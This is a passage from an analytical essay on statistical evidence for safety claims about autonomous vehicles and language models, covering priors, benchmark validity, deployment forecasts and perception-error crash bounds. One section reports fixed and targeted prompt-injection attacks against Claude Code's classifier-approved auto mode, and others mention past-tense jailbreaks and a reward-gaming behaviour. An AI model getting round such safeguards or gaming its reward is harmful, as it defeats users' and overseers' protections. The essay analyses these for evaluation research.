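RAND's 275 million miles is almost exactly what an assessor with even prior odds would need. An assessor who doubts that the goal has been met needs considerably more, so the conservative method can require more or fewer miles than RAND's, depending on the assessor's prior confidence.

Because the partial prior gives no reason to believe in any failure rate below the goal, ε, no amount of driving can support a stricter claim. At 90% prior confidence, claiming a rate less than about a third above the goal takes more miles than the RAND formula requires. Weaker claims need far fewer miles. For a farm vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 by RAND's method.

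A single death greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. With 90% prior confidence in the same goal, a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles needs about 186 million miles without a death but, according to Zhao and colleagues, 3.88 billion miles with one. The worst prior changes once a death occurs: it now gives a good vehicle the lowest failure rate anyone thinks possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for events such as a tyre failing at speed. A death would be so improbable for such a vehicle that it multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about four million. Raising this floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement after a death to about 2.2 billion miles, although the floor hardly matters before one occurs.

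No single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. The prior that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses either prior in place of the other gets an answer that is too optimistic.

### Failures of more than one type

Software often fails in several ways. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a vehicle proposes and either allows it or intervenes. Each time, the monitor can intervene needlessly (a false positive, with probability P), allow a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative, with probability Q), or decide correctly (with probability 1 − P − Q).

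They illustrate the model with a synthetic log of 50,000 decisions by one software version in one set of driving conditions. It contains two false positives, two false negatives and 49,996 correct decisions. Compiling such a log from real driving is laborious because, when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what the vehicle would otherwise have done to judge whether the braking was necessary.

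A simpler log would record only that four failures occurred, not their types. The probability of the detailed log is proportional to P²Q²(1 − P − Q)^49,996, and the simpler log replaces P²Q² with (P + Q)⁴. Suppose that one monitor averages 4 false positives and 4 false negatives per 100,000 decisions, while another averages 0.1 false positives and 7.9 false negatives. The simpler log cannot distinguish them, because their total error rates are equal, even though the second lets more dangerous manoeuvres through. The detailed log is about 410 times more probable under the first monitor's error rates than under the second's.

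Salako and Muhammad tested whether adopting the worst prior makes up for the detail missing from the simpler log. They used the beliefs from the vehicle example, applied to errors per decision, so the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total error rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and requires 95% confidence. As long as the monitor makes no errors, the assessor needs the same number of decisions with either kind of log.

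The results differ after one error. If the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before the error, the assessor whose log didn't record the type of error would regain 95% confidence after roughly ten billion more correct decisions. An assessor who knew the type, and who assumed that neither type could be rarer than 10⁻¹⁵, would need about ten trillion. One who set a minimum only for the total error rate would permanently lose all confidence.

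The difference comes from what a sceptic can suppose about a good monitor. If the log gives only totals, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor has a tiny error rate, which makes the observed failure unlikely but the successes likely. If the log also gives the type of error, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor errs nearly as often as its goal permits, but almost always with the other type. The observed error is then almost impossible for a good monitor, and the successes are weaker evidence that the monitor is good. If the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor never makes that type of error, a single one shows that the monitor is not good.

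The guarantee of conservatism thus holds only for a given record and statistical model. When the record omits failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures, of which there are five for four failures, and keeping the lowest confidence. They prove that the confidence calculated from totals alone is never lower than the lowest confidence across the splits. The size of the gap in their example, however, depends on the assumed minimum of 10⁻¹⁵, and they do not translate errors per decision into crashes. A language model benchmark that adds insults and weapon instructions into one failure count also loses information about failure types.

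### The evidence behind the prior

One objection to the mileage table is that the required mileage depends mostly on the prior. Raising the prior from 10% to 90% reduces the requirement by 407 million miles, and at 95% no driving is necessary. Strigini, one of the method's developers, largely accepts this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to the same mailing list, which says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have before it. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had made the same point about airliners in 1993. For a claim of at most one accident in a billion flight hours, the hours flown before certification added almost nothing to prior confidence, and they thought that the other evidence behind such claims did not make them plausible either.

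Prior confidence is itself a claim and needs its own evidence. Strigini argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant safety precautions, so an analysis that looks only at mileage ignores relevant evidence. According to Zhao and colleagues, the most promising source of evidence is a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. Among similar systems that passed similar verification, the fraction that proved free of dangerous faults in long use then gives the starting value of θ. Simulated driving can raise this value, but the assessor must not then count the same simulated miles again as operation.

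This is the right standard, but it is hard to meet at such low rates. To be 95% confident that at least nine in ten comparable systems met their goal, an assessor would need to check about 29 of them and find that all had met it. Confirming that even one vehicle type causes less than one death in nine billion miles takes tens of billions of miles of driving. Zhao and colleagues leave open how anyone could support priors strong enough for the safety levels people now want from automated vehicles. Until someone answers that, the 69 million miles is best read as conditional on the 90% prior confidence, which deserves more scrutiny than the driving.

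For the chat assistant, the claim was at most one serious injury in ten million conversations. With a goal a hundred times stricter and 90% prior confidence of having met it, the formula requires about 7.5 million conversations without an injury, compared with 30 million under the rule of three. A service with a hundred million conversations a day would reach either number within hours, but the developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer, so it is hard to confirm that none of them led to an injury. The 90% is also harder to justify than it would be for a car, because a filter that blocks harmful answers is usually a learned model itself, and engineers cannot verify it as they would a simple emergency stop.

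### Whether an update resets the count

These calculations assume that the system does not change while the evidence accumulates. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software and hardware releases. The company explains that dividing the miles by release would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison. It treats the total as evidence of Waymo's effect on crashes so far, and uses separate tests to decide whether each new release is ready.

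Starting again from zero after every update would waste relevant evidence, and carrying the whole record forward would assume that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues' second theorem covers the cases in between. The assessor adds one more partial belief, the confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and again looks for the worst prior that fits. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. The new version then needs

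- no further miles if φ is 100%,
- about 19 million if φ is 99%,
- about 170 million if φ is 80%.

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed because the 90% prior confidence was in the old version. It applies to the new version only through the belief that the new version is no worse, which in the worst case leaves 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. An assessor who started at 70% with no earlier driving would need about 194 million miles, so the old version's record reduces the miles needed by only about an eighth. The same calculation applies to an unchanged vehicle that moves to a new city.

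When φ is 80%, a very long failure-free record for the old version eventually lowers confidence in the new one. The record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and under the worst prior that is when the new version falls short.

So φ also needs evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) put system changes in a separate branch of the argument in their safety case templates, with claims that the agreed changes are adequate and that engineers implement and deploy them correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulated driving before each release and libraries of tests that repeat earlier problem cases. They don't accept steady improvement over past versions as sufficient evidence, because one update can make the system worse even if the average trend continues. A forecast fitted to the earlier versions would not reflect that decline until the next failure.

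They allow an exception when a simple safety subsystem keeps the overall failure rate low and does not itself change. An assessor may then treat that rate as constant while developers retrain the software the subsystem protects. This is only an approximation, since retraining changes which errors the subsystem has to catch.

A new language model is a clearer case. Zhao and colleagues count a thoroughly retrained component as a significant change, and successive models often differ by more than that. If the chat assistant's old model had completed its 7.5 million conversations, its successor would need about 2 million more at a φ of 99% and about 19 million at 80%. A φ of 99% would be hard to defend in general, because Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than the previous Opus model in Anthropic's tests.

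Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to the periods between significant updates. They cite a policy called confidence bootstrapping, which spreads the risk of a new version over time. The developer first releases the version to a fleet small enough that modest prior confidence implies a low probability of an accident in the next stretch of driving, then enlarges the fleet as accident-free driving accumulates. Frequent updates limit this approach, because each version may have only a few weeks to accumulate its own record.

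## Whether the test measures the hazard

When a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, analysts are counting the harm itself. A benchmark counts something else, such as refusals or an automated grader's verdicts. If those have little to do with the harm, a longer benchmark measures them more precisely but adds little evidence about safety.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with intelligence tests, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies psychologists' terms to AI. Three kinds of validity matter here. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. Content validity is how well the test items cover the relevant cases, and predictive validity is how well the score predicts later outcomes, such as injuries.

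Reliability is a separate matter. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, whether or not that result means anything.

A recent benchmark shows that a test can have one of these properties without another. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party, in simulated workspaces full of messy files. Each model ran in several harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and take actions, for 53,100 runs in total. On 90 of the tasks, another language model judged each run against a list of criteria. Some criteria concern correctness and others safety, such as whether the agent keeps private information out of an email.

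The construct validity of the safety criteria is mixed. In the publicly released tasks, the safety criterion that agents fail most often requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. Almost 80% of runs failed it, but an answer that never mentions the pickup fails too. Koc and colleagues find that omissions count as failures in six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the public set, and conclude that these criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. A forgotten pickup is a real hazard, but a reader who takes "safety" to mean avoiding harmful actions would misread the score. The share of runs that failed a safety criterion was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for GPT-6 Astra, but 6.8 points higher among runs that left any files behind.

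Content validity is good for common requests. Software sorted more than 10 million real user queries into clusters, and the researchers based the tasks on the 250 largest. This procedure is likely to miss dangerous requests that few people make.

To check the judge's reliability, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of the same criteria without seeing its verdicts. On safety criteria, the people confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The judge failed 6% of safety criteria across the benchmark. If the sample's proportions held across the whole benchmark, the true failure rate would be about 7%, close to the judge's figure, but the judge would have passed about half of the true failures. The sample is too small to estimate that share precisely, but it shows that a total can be roughly right when many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

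It is unknown whether the scores predict incidents in real use. Koc and colleagues did not compare the two, and they acknowledge that their study has no principled way to measure harm.

### Correct answers and safe ones

ShellBench also directly measures how much a capability score reveals about safety. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion, compared with 21.3% of the remaining runs. A correct run is therefore only weak evidence of a safe one, since it lowers the odds of a safety failure by a factor of 1.7.

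Even that factor may be too high, because an incomplete answer can fail on correctness and safety at once. With other criteria, correctness and safety scores could move in opposite directions. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) warns that an agent that fails to carry out a task may look safe only because it leaks no information. It recommends scoring capability and safety separately and examining everything an agent does, since an agent can mishandle data along the way and still produce a correct final output.

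### Reliable scores without construct validity

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring tool for organisations that must choose between models before anyone has written a suitable benchmark. Its example is a Norwegian public agency. One language model plays the user in eight scenarios, the candidate model responds, and a third model grades the conversation. After ten repetitions, a model's average score settles to within about one point on a 100-point scale.

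As a positive control, they also compared ordinary models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With sufficiently capable models as user and grader, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered one at least 89% of the time. The tool thus responds to at least one difference that matters for safety. Gautam and colleagues say explicitly that this does not establish construct validity for Norwegian public services, which they leave to the agency and its experts. The control is also an easy one, because an agency chooses between two ordinary models, which probably differ much less.

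Another check on construct validity is whether different tests of the same property agree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and finds that different benchmarks produce contradictory safety rankings. Either some of these benchmarks do not measure safety, or "safety" covers several properties that a model can have to different degrees. In both cases, a high rank on one benchmark is poor evidence that a model is safe in general.

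Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish constructs, which are abstract properties like mathematical reasoning that nobody can measure directly, from criteria that anyone can check, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook. A high score on Olympiad problems is fairly good evidence of accuracy on the textbook but poor evidence of human-level reasoning, so they assess the validity of each claim separately instead of calling the test valid or invalid. Safety is a construct, but a limit of one serious injury in ten million conversations is closer to a criterion, because someone could in principle count the injuries. Predictive validity matters most for such claims, so it is enough that the score predicts the injuries, whatever abstract property it reflects.

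### Two reviews of existing benchmarks

*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences. About half test an abstract property, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only half come with reasons to think they measure what they should. Just 16% use statistical tests when comparing models. 38% reuse material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which models may have seen in training.

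That review covers benchmarks of every kind. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand, recording which risks each one covers, how it quantifies risk and how it connects its scores to the real world. They regard their counts as indicative rather than exact.

- 170 benchmarks (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger a known risk, and only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen.
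- 166 (79%) reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify the distinctions.
- 143 (68%) use single exchanges, although many people talk to a model at length.
- 79 (38%) base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

The first two findings are more serious for some claims than for others. A deployment safety claim names its harm in advance, so testing for a known risk is appropriate. The fixed triggers are a bigger problem, because people find new ways to ask for the same thing. The likelihood ratio formula takes a pass or fail count as input, but that count misleads when a "fail" can be anything from a rude remark to working instructions for a weapon, since the claim is usually about only one of these. Both findings are serious for the broader claim that a model is safe, and Yu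 and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for that claim.

### From the test distribution to the deployment distribution

Even a benchmark that measures the right kind of error may sample the wrong requests. In Kaur's extreme case, all the harmful answers come from a type of request that the test rarely includes. For example, a model might answer every request in one dialect harmfully and every other request safely. If each test prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in that dialect, but nine out of ten requests in use are, a test of 520 prompts would find no harmful answers 99.5% of the time, while 90% of the answers in use would be harmful. A much larger test would probably reveal the fault, but for a test of any size, a dialect could be rare enough to escape detection.

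Any limit on the error rate in use therefore depends on an assumption linking test and deployment, such as that no type of request is more than c times as common in use as in the test. Each type then contributes at most c times as much to the error rate in use as it does to the error rate on the test, so

error rate in use ≤ c × error rate on test items.

AdvBench's 520 clean prompts put an upper bound of 0.57% on the second rate. If c were 10, the bound in use would be 5.7%. In the dialect example c is 90,000, so the bound is useless. If a type of request never appears in the test, no finite c gives a valid bound. AdvBench contains no homework questions or recipes, so a developer needs separate evidence that the model answers those safely.

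Kaur tried to measure how far apart the distributions are by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. Two methods of scoring text similarity gave nearly the same result. The benchmark prompts' average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, but only about 0.056 to the real queries. The two benchmarks are therefore narrow and don't resemble ordinary traffic.

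This is less alarming than it sounds, because designers of adversarial benchmarks want prompts that ordinary users don't write. For a claim about misuse, the prompts should be compared with real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Kaur thinks building one would help more than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Similarity of wording is also only a rough guide, since attackers have got past refusals just by putting a request in the past tense.

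### Weighting scores by prevalence

A different linking assumption works category by category. If a model fails equally often on, say, violent requests in the test and in use, an evaluator can multiply its failure rate in that category by the category's share of real traffic. Yu and colleagues propose the formula

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in use.

They apply it to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Two of the four values they print do not follow from the formula. They give 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, but their inputs yield about 1.5 × 10⁻³ and 9.0 × 10⁻³. The violence figure is too high and the sexual content figure too low, each by a factor of about 7.5, as if someone had swapped the two rows. The table shows the recomputed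 values.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Calibrated frequency | Roughly one query in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 650 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 110 |

The correction changes which category looks worst. Violence has the lowest refusal rate, but failures to refuse sexual content are six times as frequent because people ask for it much more often. Yu and colleagues' main point still holds despite the error. Failures to refuse differ about ninefold between the best and worst categories before weighting, and about 800-fold between the rarest and most frequent afterwards.

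The weighted figures are estimates of how often the model complies with requests in each category, not of how much harm results. Compliance with a request for an erotic story may harm nobody, while one answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's prompts are as hard to refuse as real ones. If they are more blatant than users' requests, the model will refuse them more often, and the weighted frequency will be too low.

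Yu and colleagues also use one score to estimate an expected annual cost. In HarmBench tests, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of attempts. They assume that 1% of queries are such attempts, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, that a medium-sized service handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that a case costs $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they report as on the order of $10,000.

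They offer this only as an illustration. The 1% input is clearly too high, because it is the share of all queries that look like attempts to get round a model's safeguards, whatever their subject. If a tenth of those concerned copyright, the expected cost would fall to about $1,400. Repeating the HarmBench test with more prompts would not help settle this, since the benchmark score is only one of five factors.

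The unit used to state a safety claim also matters. In another illustration, Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both fell below the "good" threshold 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assumed it reaches so many more teenagers. A health official planning a response would care about that difference. The two models would look much more alike in a deployment safety claim stated as a rate per conversation.

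### When evidence settles a decision

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* proposes a strict test of whether a score is enough to settle a decision. A benchmark is claim-complete if any two systems with the same benchmark evidence should be treated the same way. If one should be released and the other held back, the evidence lacks something the decision depends on, and recalculating from the same evidence cannot supply it.

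The paper applies this test to Tox21, a public set of toxicity measurements on chemical compounds. It groups compounds that gave identical results on seven laboratory assays and checks whether they also agree on an eighth, which detects activation of p53, a protein involved in the response to DNA damage. In 97.9% of the groups, compounds gave different results on the eighth assay. By this standard, the seven assays are almost useless for decisions about the eighth.

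Yet following the majority in each group would have led to the wrong decision for only 1.19% of compounds. A single exception makes a group mixed, even if hundreds of other compounds agree. But the low error rate makes the assays look better than they are, because most compounds don't activate p53. The paper therefore also reports how much the assays improve on always making the most common choice, and they remove only about 15% of the errors. For most purposes, this figure is more informative than either of the others.

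As a standard for release, claim-completeness would rule out nearly all statistical evidence, as the case of the chat assistant shows. Suppose one model never answers an AdvBench-like prompt harmfully, another does so once in a thousand prompts, and a regulator would release only the first. The second model would still have about a 59% chance of giving 520 clean answers, so a clean result on 520 prompts is not claim-complete. Neither is a clean result on 5,000 prompts or 5 million, because the second model could still pass by luck, even though larger tests provide much stronger evidence.

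It works better as a check for a missing kind of measurement. In one of the paper's simulations, the right action depended partly on a property that the benchmark did not record. When that property mattered most, an evaluator could settle the decision for only 45.4% of candidates, even with error-free benchmark measurements. The practical advice is to measure the missing property, even crudely. In a test on materials data, where the decision depended on an electronic property called the band gap, a second estimate of the band gap settled 72% of cases, while a measurement chosen for its resemblance to the existing benchmark settled 15%. Similarly, a developer whose model has responded safely to 520 harmful requests may learn more from testing it in a few dozen long conversations than from another 520 prompts.

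### Fixed and targeted tests

An attacker chooses inputs because they make the system fail, so the next input need not resemble any sample of past ones. A case from August 2026 shows how large the difference can be. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier rather than the user approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the model Opus 5.

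Less than three weeks later, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported success rates of 60–80% against the same model in the same mode. The attack was designed for that target, and the trial was small. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five.

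Chance can't explain the difference between the two results. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.42% if the 720 attempts were independent, and 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios were. Three successes in five runs are compatible with rates from about 15% to 95%, far above either bound. The attacks were also different. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so that they would be new to all the models in the comparison. This makes the comparison between models fair, and in the same test 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. Optimising against the older model also means that nobody in the test was looking for Opus 5's weak points.

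The targeted trial is strong evidence that a capable attacker can defeat auto mode, because a few successes are enough to show that. It provides almost no information about how often users suffer such attacks, which depends on how many attackers try and whether users visit their pages. The 0 in 720 result does not measure that rate either. Anthropic similarly warns against reading the classifier's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks, from a different test, as its miss rate on real traffic.

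The trial also does not refute Anthropic's original claim that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user approving actions by hand. In a study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. To challenge that comparison, someone would have to run the targeted attack against users who approve actions themselves. But a company that plans to let the agent read untrusted websites unsupervised needs a claim about determined attackers, and the five targeted runs are stronger evidence about that claim than the 720 fixed ones.

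### Forecasts checked against real traffic

The most direct way to establish predictive validity is to make a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. Their method has four main steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
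2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated grader to count each type of misbehaviour in these replies.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 types of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their main forecasts before looking at the results. They compared the method with Challenging Prompts, the deliberately difficult conversations for which OpenAI reports scores in its system cards.

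When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Challenging Prompts was right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. If each method is equally accurate for rises and falls, a forecast of improvement from the simulation multiplies the odds of a real improvement by 11.5, and one from Challenging Prompts multiplies them by 1.2. Both factors apply only when the rate changes by at least a factor of 1.5, and nobody knows before release whether it will.

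The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of a release and a misbehaviour type, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some types of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast may correlate well. Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8.

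Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. One exception was "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had emerged with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in the tools available to the model. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering may therefore reduce these errors, but some uncertainty would remain because rates change during a deployment, often by more from week to week than from one model to the next.

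An error of a factor of two to five is tolerable if the forecast is a hundred times below the permitted rate. It is too large to distinguish an unsafe rate from a rate half as high, which is the comparison Kaur's sample sizes are based on.

The study also does not test the last inference, from misbehaviour to harm. The same grader produced both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so any type of harmful answer it missed would be absent from both, and the two would still agree. The sample excluded business customers, API users and conversations with attached files. It was also too small to test claims about the rarest harms. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had come from one model and none had led to an injury, the 95% upper bound would be about one in 430,000, well above the limit of one in ten million in the chat assistant's claim.

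Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from WildChat instead of OpenAI's own records, and found the forecasts less accurate but still informative. An outside auditor could therefore estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use without a company's private data, although only the company can check the forecast against its own traffic.

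## From detection accuracy to crash risk

OpenAI's forecasts cover misbehaviour but not the harm that follows, because nobody can calculate what a user will do with a harmful answer. For a vehicle detector, engineers can derive a crash rate from a test score because they can calculate how far a car travels before it stops. They can also see which steps the result depends on. The score that detection benchmarks usually report is a poor starting point for this calculation.

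### Mean average precision

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence value. To check a box, the benchmark software divides the space it shares with the true box by the total space the two cover, a ratio called intersection over union. A car often counts as correctly detected only if this ratio is at least 0.7. Two measures follow:

precision = correct detections / all detections

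recall = correct detections / all real objects

Including detections with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over object types such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

These formulas contain no term for where an object is or how fast the vehicle is approaching it. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane costs a detector as much recall as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. Even if both cars were in the vehicle's path, the two misses would be very different. For a stationary obstacle, their braking formula reduces to

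required deceleration = v² / [2 × (distance − v × reaction time)].

At 40 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the vehicle needs to brake at 1.3 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice, to stop in time for an obstacle first detected at 50 metres. If it first detects the obstacle at 10 metres, it needs to brake at 9.3 m/s², close to the limit of what tyres can deliver.

The formulas also leave out how misses are spread over time. Fourteen missed frames reduce recall by the same amount whether they affect fourteen different cars for a tenth of a second each or one car for 1.4 seconds. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a following vehicle had fewer collisions as it detected the vehicle ahead more often, but only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much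 larger effect.

### What the driving standards ask for

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware faults and systematic faults. A detector that overlooks an oddly shaped trailer may not be malfunctioning in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such cases, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes as risks from limitations in perception, decision-making or specification. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case but sets no pass mark for performance.

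According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers of AI components to provide a safety argument, define safety requirements for the AI system, and rigorously manage data and model development. Developers derive these safety requirements partly from those already allocated to the AI system. Someone must therefore have decided how much of the vehicle's permitted risk the detector may account for, and that decision needs a linking argument.

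### The stopped-car calculation

Salay and colleagues wrote a template for such an argument. Its top claim sets an upper limit on the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving is a crash caused by a perception error. The template divides this limit among types of dangerous scenario and reserves a share for scenarios that nobody listed. Within each scenario, it multiplies the three terms described earlier, for the scenario, the hazardous misses and the crash. The arithmetic leading to the top claim is deductive, so the uncertainty lies only in the inputs and in the formula that connects single frames to patterns.

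Their worked example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, using the PointPillars detector. The calculation goes as follows:

1. **Find the shortest dangerous interruption.** The car starts to brake comfortably about 35 metres away. In the worst case, it loses sight of the stopped vehicle at 19.65 metres and accelerates for 0.48 seconds. It is then doing about 34 km/h with 15.5 metres left, barely enough for emergency braking.
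2. **Convert the interruption into misses.** At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracking software drops a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14.
3. **Count the opportunities.** A comfortable stop from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.
4. **Calculate the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.** If each frame has the same independent miss probability p, this is the sum, for k from 14 to 55, of C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k), where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

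Salay and colleagues do this separately for ordinary scenes and crowded ones, which they define as having more than ten objects within 40 metres. For each type, they use the upper end of a 99% confidence interval on the miss rate.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses per approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
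| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one hazardous approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues then assume that there is a stopped car at every intersection, that intersections are 500 metres apart, and that every hazardous pattern ends in a crash. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so an approach ends in about 0.22% of frames, and the bound is

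1 × (9.98 × 10⁻⁵) × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

At 36,000 frames an hour, this is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The safety claim for this detector allowed one crash in ten million kilometres, so the bound is about 2,000 times too high. It is also three to four times the limit of 89 crashes per million miles in the safety-case template that Salay and colleagues set out to improve.

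The calculation therefore supports neither claim. It also doesn't show that the vehicle would crash this often, because several inputs are deliberately pessimistic. Few roads have a stopped car at every intersection, and not every interruption ends in a crash. In simulated highway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found collisions in 27.3% of runs in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Using that figure here would lower the bound by a factor of less than four. The figure comes from a different vehicle and scenario, but even a large error in it would matter less than the assumptions about misses.

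### How the miss rate affects the bound

Removing the margin for sampling error lowers the miss rate in ordinary scenes from 6.7% to 5.2%, and the chance of a hazardous approach from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about 19. The effect is this large because a hazardous approach requires at least 14 misses, so the formula raises the miss rate to the 14th power or higher. Calculated crash risk may therefore differ tenfold between two detectors that look interchangeable on a leaderboard because their miss rates are within a percentage point or two.

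Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total because few were sampled, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in ordinary scenes. The 4.5% miss rate comes from only three misses in 67 frames, so the true rate could be much higher. At the observed rate, the chance of a hazardous approach in a crowded scene would be about one in ten million, but allowing for the sampling margin raises it almost 20,000-fold.

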